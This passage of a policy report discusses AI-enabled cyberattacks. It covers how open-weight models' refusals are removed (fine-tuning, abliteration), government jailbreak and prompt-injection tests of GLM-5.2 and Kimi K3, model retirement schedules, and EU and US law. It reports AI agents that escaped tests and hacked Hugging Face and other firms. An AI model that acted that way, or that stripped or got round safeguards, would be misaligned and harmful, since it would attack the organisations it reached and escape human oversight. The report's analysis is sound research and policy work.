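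Anyone who has the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies, until it is once again likely to comply. This takes far less data and computing power than the original training, because the model can already program. Another method, called abliteration, finds a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and changes the weights to suppress it. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI, concludes that the safeguards of all open-weight models can probably be removed.

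A developer could try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's main training so that no one could unlock it later. This is hard with hacking knowledge, because a model that couldn't find flaws in code would also be worse at ordinary programming.

The maker of an open-weight model can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. It can publish a safer version, but people can keep running, copying and sharing the old one without contacting the maker. Attackers have no reason to switch, even if honest users do. The old model remains available as long as somebody keeps a copy.

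### How open models respond to malicious requests

The most detailed recent government test of an open-weight model's refusals is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, including building exploits, committing sabotage and avoiding detection. Each stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose, so the model should have refused them all. CAISI first sent the requests as written, then repeated them with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model. AI graders decided which answers fully complied.

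GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, with and without the jailbreak. The jailbreak even tended to make its answers less detailed.

By contrast, the model never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that didn't mention a malicious purpose. The tasks came from ExploitBench, a test built around known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model had up to 300 turns to write the most powerful exploit it could. This work has both legitimate and malicious uses, so refusing wouldn't always have been right, but an attacker could get the same help by leaving out the purpose.

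CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its safety training intact, so the 30 malicious requests mainly measure how well the model resists an attacker who relies on prompting alone. An attacker who first removed the model's refusals could get more help than the results show.

Some other open-weight models have been easier to misuse. Just Security mentions a DeepSeek model that complied with every request in a CAISI test of hacking and online scams. In July, CAISI (2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly examined Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated company network.

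### How far they trail closed models

Even if an open-weight model never refuses, its abilities limit the harm it can do. To measure what each model could do, CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models whose classifiers and similar safeguards were off. The table shows the percentage of exploit milestones each model reached on ExploitBench and the percentage of hacking puzzles it solved in another test.

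| Model | Exploit milestones reached | Hacking puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |

Across all its cyber tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable as Opus 4.6. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, four months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Withdrawing Opus 4.6 would therefore no longer deny that level of ability to attackers who could run GLM-5.2. It could still hinder those who don't know how to run such a model or can't afford the hardware. Attackers can rent data-centre chips, as CAISI did, and the requests to Symantec's decoy show that some try to use other people's servers.

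Kimi K3 was more capable than GLM-5.2. AISI tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with seven of ten for the most successful closed model. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the models would probably do worse against a well-protected company.

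Based on the completion rates, an attacker running Kimi K3 would succeed about 10 percent of the time, with no provider's safeguards to get past. With the closed model, the chance of success is 70 percent multiplied by the chance of bypassing its safeguards for the whole attack. If a bypass works one time in ten, the result is 7 percent, so Kimi K3 is the better choice. The closed model is better only if the bypass works more than about one time in seven. Ten attempts per model are too few for exact rates, but the example shows how strong safeguards on a closed model can make a weaker open one more attractive.

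The most serious kind of exploit in ExploitBench lets an attacker run any code they choose. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it for 20 on average. For attacks that depend on this kind of exploit, restricting the closed models still made a large difference in July.

The gap between open and closed models may not last long. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that leading open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

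In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held. The two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses, and neither completed the hardest one. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and made its weights available for anyone to download in November, five months after the US government required a license before any foreign national could use Mythos 5.

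Three simulated networks are a narrow basis for comparing two models, and Anthropic has since released stronger ones. But if open models continue to trail closed ones by four to seven months, restricting a closed model mainly delays attackers from getting similar tools. That delay is valuable if defenders use it to find and repair flaws.

### The case for open weights

Open-weight models also help defenders, including those excluded from vetted-access programmes. A company can run one without waiting for approval or sending confidential files to a provider, and can adapt it to its own systems. Hugging Face's investigation in July is the clearest example.

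Downloadable models also benefit researchers. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on servers it controlled, so it didn't need Z.ai to provide access. Other researchers can test the same weights years later to check whether they get the same result. They can also study how safety training changes a model internally, which is much harder when a company offers only the model's answers.

Open weights also make customers less dependent on one supplier. In June, a government order took Fable 5 away from every customer within hours, and Anthropic can withdraw vetted access if it sees activity that violates its policies. A downloaded model keeps working after such decisions because nobody can switch off a user's copy. However, the strongest open models in these government tests came from Chinese companies, so users who rely on them would depend on those companies for future versions.

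Running a model independently brings its own risks. Investigators often have to give a model files that an attacker wrote, and those files could contain a prompt injection. In CAISI's tests, none of 31 public prompt injection attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open models but not for as long as the closed American ones. The owner also has to secure the server, or somebody else may use it for an attack.

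The argument over open weights became more urgent in October 2026, after a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, considers this the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialize. The disclosures alone don't establish how much of the danger came from open models, since closed models can find such flaws too. Companies that had to fix their software quickly also had a use for a capable model that wouldn't refuse to examine an exploit.

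## Retirement schedules and laws that reach models already on the market

AI companies retire old models on published schedules that have little to do with how easily people can misuse the models. In early December 2026, customers could still choose among six generations of Opus, the oldest more than a year old. A government that wanted one of these models off the market sooner would need a law that applies to models already on sale, and the new AI laws differ on whether they cover such models.

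### Notice periods and current dates

According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. Anthropic sets an earliest retirement date for each model, usually one year after release, but often keeps the model for longer. Haiku 4.5 passed its earliest retirement date in October 2026 and is still on sale. Anthropic will retire Opus 4.5, the model that the novice used against fourteen companies, on January 22, 2027, almost a year after Opus 4.6 replaced it.

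Anthropic could retire Opus 4.6 as early as February 5, 2027, but it would have to announce this by December 7, 2026, to give 60 days' notice. It already lists the model as "legacy," its label for models that get no further updates and might be retired later.

OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring its main models and three for specialized ones, such as the Codex models. It may retire a model sooner if safety or legal compliance requires it, an exception that Anthropic's page doesn't mention. GPT-5.3-Codex will work until April 1, 2027, six months after OpenAI announced its retirement. *The June–July 2026 Model Sunset* (Vaughan, 2026) gives May 8 as the announcement date for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, and July 23 as that model's last day on the API, only about eleven weeks later.

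Google often redirects requests for an old model to a newer one. Gemini 3.7 Flash came out on August 13, 2026, and by October 8 Google was sending its traffic to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google did the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro on December 1, after a month's notice, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Redirecting helps security because an attacker who requests the old model gets the new one and its safeguards. But honest customers also get a model they may not have tested, and the switch from Gemini 2.5 Pro included technical changes that can break existing software.

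The table shows the dates for some older models on their makers' own platforms.

| Model | Released | Retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Redirected since December 1, 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | Not before October 15, 2026 (still on sale) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | January 22, 2027 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | July 23, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Not before February 5, 2027 |
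| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | April 1, 2027 |

Other platforms don't always follow these dates. Anthropic's schedule covers Microsoft Foundry and the other cloud services that Anthropic operates, but Amazon and Google set their own dates for Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude. For Opus 4.6, Google Cloud gives the same earliest retirement date as Anthropic. A platform can also drop a model early. In *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated* (2026), GitHub announced that it would remove GPT-5.2-Codex from most of its Copilot coding assistant on June 5, seven weeks before OpenAI's shutdown date.

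Even a single company's services can list conflicting retirement information for the same model. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user points out that one Google page listed no shutdown date for the model, while another gave October 20, 2026.

Access can also depend on how a customer signs in. On August 31, OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 from Codex for people signed in with a ChatGPT account, but those using an API key could keep it, according to OpenAI's release notes. OpenAI didn't present this as a security measure, and it would have been a weak one because attackers often use stolen API keys.

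### The partial retirement of Claude Opus 3

Retirement doesn't always end public access. Anthropic released Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it on January 5, 2026. But the company kept the model in its chat app for all paying users and offered it on the API by request, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It planned to approve these requests "liberally."

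Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, which includes interviewing the model about its retirement. Anthropic is unsure whether its models have moral status and tries to act on the preferences they express when it can easily do so. In its interview, Opus 3 expressed interest in sharing its "musings" outside conversations with users, so Anthropic gave it a blog. Staff review its essays before posting them but don't edit them.

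Anthropic chose to keep Opus 3 available because many users were attached to it and researchers found it interesting. It hasn't promised to do the same for other models, since the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models kept available.

Keeping Opus 3 available probably poses little security risk. TechCrunch found that the model still broke Anthropic's rules on sexual content in August, but it is far less capable than the models attackers used for hacking in 2025 and 2026. The same arrangement for Opus 4.6 would carry more risk, because anyone with a paid subscription could keep using a model that can write working exploits.

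### Reasons to keep old models and reasons to withdraw them

Customers need time to move their products to a new model. A new model may respond differently to the same instructions, so a careful company has to repeat its tests before switching. For a bank or hospital with many such products, 60 days may not be enough.

Researchers, including those who study safety, also need old models. To find out whether newer models really refuse more often, they need to run the old and new ones under the same conditions. JAWS-Bench used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its AI judge. Anthropic retired that model in February 2026, so nobody can now repeat the original test exactly through the public APIs. GPT-4.1, one of the models tested, will leave OpenAI's API on January 14, 2027.

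Anthropic acknowledges these downsides and has committed to preserving its models' weights. It hopes to make past models publicly available again someday. If it did so without adding new safeguards, it would bring back weaknesses that its later models don't have.

The main argument for withdrawing models early is that older ones tend to be easier to jailbreak. Keeping many generations on sale also makes each new jailbreak harder to deal with, because the provider has to check which models it works on.

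The benefit of withdrawing a model depends on what attackers could use instead. Now that open-weight models have caught up with Opus 4.6, withdrawing it would mainly hinder people who can't run an open-weight model themselves, and even they could turn to Opus 4.7.

Withdrawing Opus 4.6 earlier would have achieved more. A newer Opus replaced it in mid-April 2026, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that equaled it in CAISI's tests, came out in June. Judging by those tests, no open-weight model matched Opus 4.6 for about two months after it was replaced. Anthropic released a new Opus about every two months in 2026. If that continues and open models still trail closed ones by four to seven months, an open model will typically match an old Opus two to five months after it is replaced.

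A model that stays on sale for a year or more therefore competes with open-weight models for much of that time. Unfortunately, withdrawing it in the first few months after its replacement is released would also be hardest on customers, because many would have only just built something on it.

### Ways to keep a model with less risk

A provider can put a new classifier in front of an old model, though this causes some extra false alarms. A classifier that uses only the text of requests and answers should be easier to reuse across generations than one that monitors a model's internal activity. Anthropic's "legacy" label doesn't rule out a new classifier for Opus 4.6, because adding one doesn't update the model itself.

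A provider can close an old model to new customers without taking it away from existing ones. On September 18, 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before, and Google Cloud blocks new access to its models one month before they retire. Google made the September change to save capacity. Such a rule would also keep out an attacker who opens a new account, but not one who has stolen an existing customer's API key.

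The two measures work well together. A provider could close a model to new customers as soon as a better-protected replacement is available, then add classifiers for existing customers. Full withdrawal makes more sense if the classifiers fail against a serious jailbreak, or if so few customers remain that protecting the model isn't worth the effort.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind that power chatbots and coding agents, took effect on August 2, 2025. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) explains that the European Commission could enforce them for new models a year later and for existing models two years later. *Article 111* gives providers until August 2, 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. An amendment in July 2026 changed several other deadlines but not this one.

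The extra year matters little for closed models, because most of those that qualify will be retired by then. Anthropic retired Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, both from May 2025, in June 2026. Exceptions include Opus 3, which paying users can still access, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google released eleven days before the cut-off and still offers on its API. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, a modified version of a model also gets the later deadline if both it and the original came out before the cut-off.

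The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk," meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses this risk. *Article 55*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires providers of these models to assess and reduce risks from both their release and their use. A provider therefore can't ignore a model once a newer one is out.

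*Article 92* of the Act also lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model to judge compliance when the provider's information isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API or to its source code.

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can then request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can face a fine. The AI Office may first hold talks with the provider, and if the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding. A company that offered to add a classifier to an old model could then be legally required to do so.

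### What the EU's code of practice adds

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how a provider can meet the Act's safety requirements. The code is voluntary, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories promise to keep a model's risks acceptable throughout its life and to use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust" against jailbreaks. If the risks become unacceptable, signatories must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary and add protections before continuing.

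Some parts of the code require less for older models. Signatories must send the AI Office an updated safety report at least every six months, but only for their most capable models. They must update the report on an older model if a serious incident involving that model or a similar one, or something else, seriously undermines their earlier conclusion that it was safe enough. Signatories must also protect a model's weights from theft, unless an open-weight model is more capable. By the end of 2026, that exception might apply to Opus 4.6. That would make sense because a thief would gain little from stealing a model weaker than one anyone can download.

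The European Commission's *Recital 115* says that the duty to report an incident arises when the development or use of a model causes a serious incident, so finding a jailbreak doesn't by itself create that duty. Under the code, a company must send its first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

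According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The code requires each report to name the model involved and describe how its safeguards failed. Regulators could therefore learn which model generations attackers use, a detail Anthropic's public threat reports usually leave out. The reports go to the authorities, so the public might not learn this.

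The code also limits secrecy about jailbreaks in some cases. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Anthropic's secrecy agreement for its biology bounty has no such limit. The code guarantees access only to the most capable versions, so it does little to help someone test an older model.

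### The first European investigations

The Commission's new powers are still largely untested. In October, Euronews reported on the first attempt to apply them, over AI agents that hacked other companies (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the agents had attacked Hugging Face and three other firms, and formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December. The two companies could be fined up to 3 percent of their yearly sales.

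Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Some argue that its research exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped. That defense wouldn't help a company whose customer had misused Opus 4.6, because the model was on sale to the public. A case about an older model might therefore be legally simpler than the one the Commission is considering.

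### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU threshold, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both SB 53 and the EU code, which suggests that a company could use much the same document for both.

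The framework can cover models released before the law took effect, as long as they exceed the threshold. But a developer has to publish a separate safety report only when it releases a new model or substantially changes an existing one. Opus 4.5 came out too early for that requirement to apply, whatever its size.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. A cyberattack generally counts as one only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. Neither of Anthropic's two 2025 cases appears to meet this standard. In the espionage campaign, humans approved the break-ins, and nobody has reported damage on that scale. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, but SB 53 doesn't let it order a model off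 the market.

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. This deadline is shorter than California's and would help the authorities respond, but a jailbreak that hasn't caused or threatened a disaster probably wouldn't count as an incident.

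A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could check whether a company still applies its safety framework to its older models. Outsiders can rarely check this themselves, because companies publish most of their test results when a model is new.

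### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals to give the federal government more power over AI models, but none had become law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would come too late for Opus 4.6, which is already on sale, and approval before release can't account for jailbreaks that people find later. For older models, the power to block matters more, and its value would depend on whether the final law lets the regulator use it against a model that customers already have. The same question arises for Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which would set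 no binding safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could examine older models as well as new ones if the regulator asked them to. The draft would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It is debatable whether a hack that a criminal ordered would count as unintended. If it did, companies might retire easily jailbroken models sooner to avoid lawsuits. But most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028, when Opus 4.6 may well have been retired.

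The government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June. It could apply them immediately, but lawyers doubted that they were meant for this purpose.

### A jailbreak of Opus 4.6 under each law

Suppose that on January 10, 2027, a researcher tells Anthropic about a universal jailbreak that works on Opus 4.6. On January 20, criminals use the same technique to break into a European company and steal its customers' records. Anthropic learns on January 25 that its model was involved. The table shows how the laws then in force would probably apply.

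| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover Opus 4.6? | Yes, since its release | Only if training exceeded 10^26 operations | Probably on similar terms |
| Can an authority have it withdrawn? | Yes, the Commission can | No | Unlikely, since the Act relies on fines |
| Must Anthropic report the jailbreak on January 10? | No | No | Probably not |
| Must it report the break-in? | Yes, by January 30, if the breach is serious | Not without catastrophic harm | Probably not |

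Opus 4.6 came out six months after the EU's cut-off, so Anthropic gets no extra time to comply. Anthropic wouldn't have to file an incident report over the researcher's findings, but it might have to reassess the model's risks, because the findings show that the safeguards are weaker than the company believed. Opus 4.6 wouldn't count as a frontier model under California's SB 53 if Anthropic trained it with fewer than 10^26 operations. Illinois's law would add little in this case, since its audits don't begin until 2028.

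The Commission might also act too slowly to make a difference. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and five months later the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers. If it took as long with Opus 4.6, it would still be assessing answers in June 2027, four months after Anthropic could have retired the model.

Under the code it signed, Anthropic would have to restrict or better protect Opus 4.6 as soon as it found the risk unacceptable, even if the Commission hadn't acted. But Anthropic makes that judgment itself, and the code allows it to consider what other models on the market can do. It could argue, with some justification, that the jailbreak adds little risk when criminals can download a more capable model.
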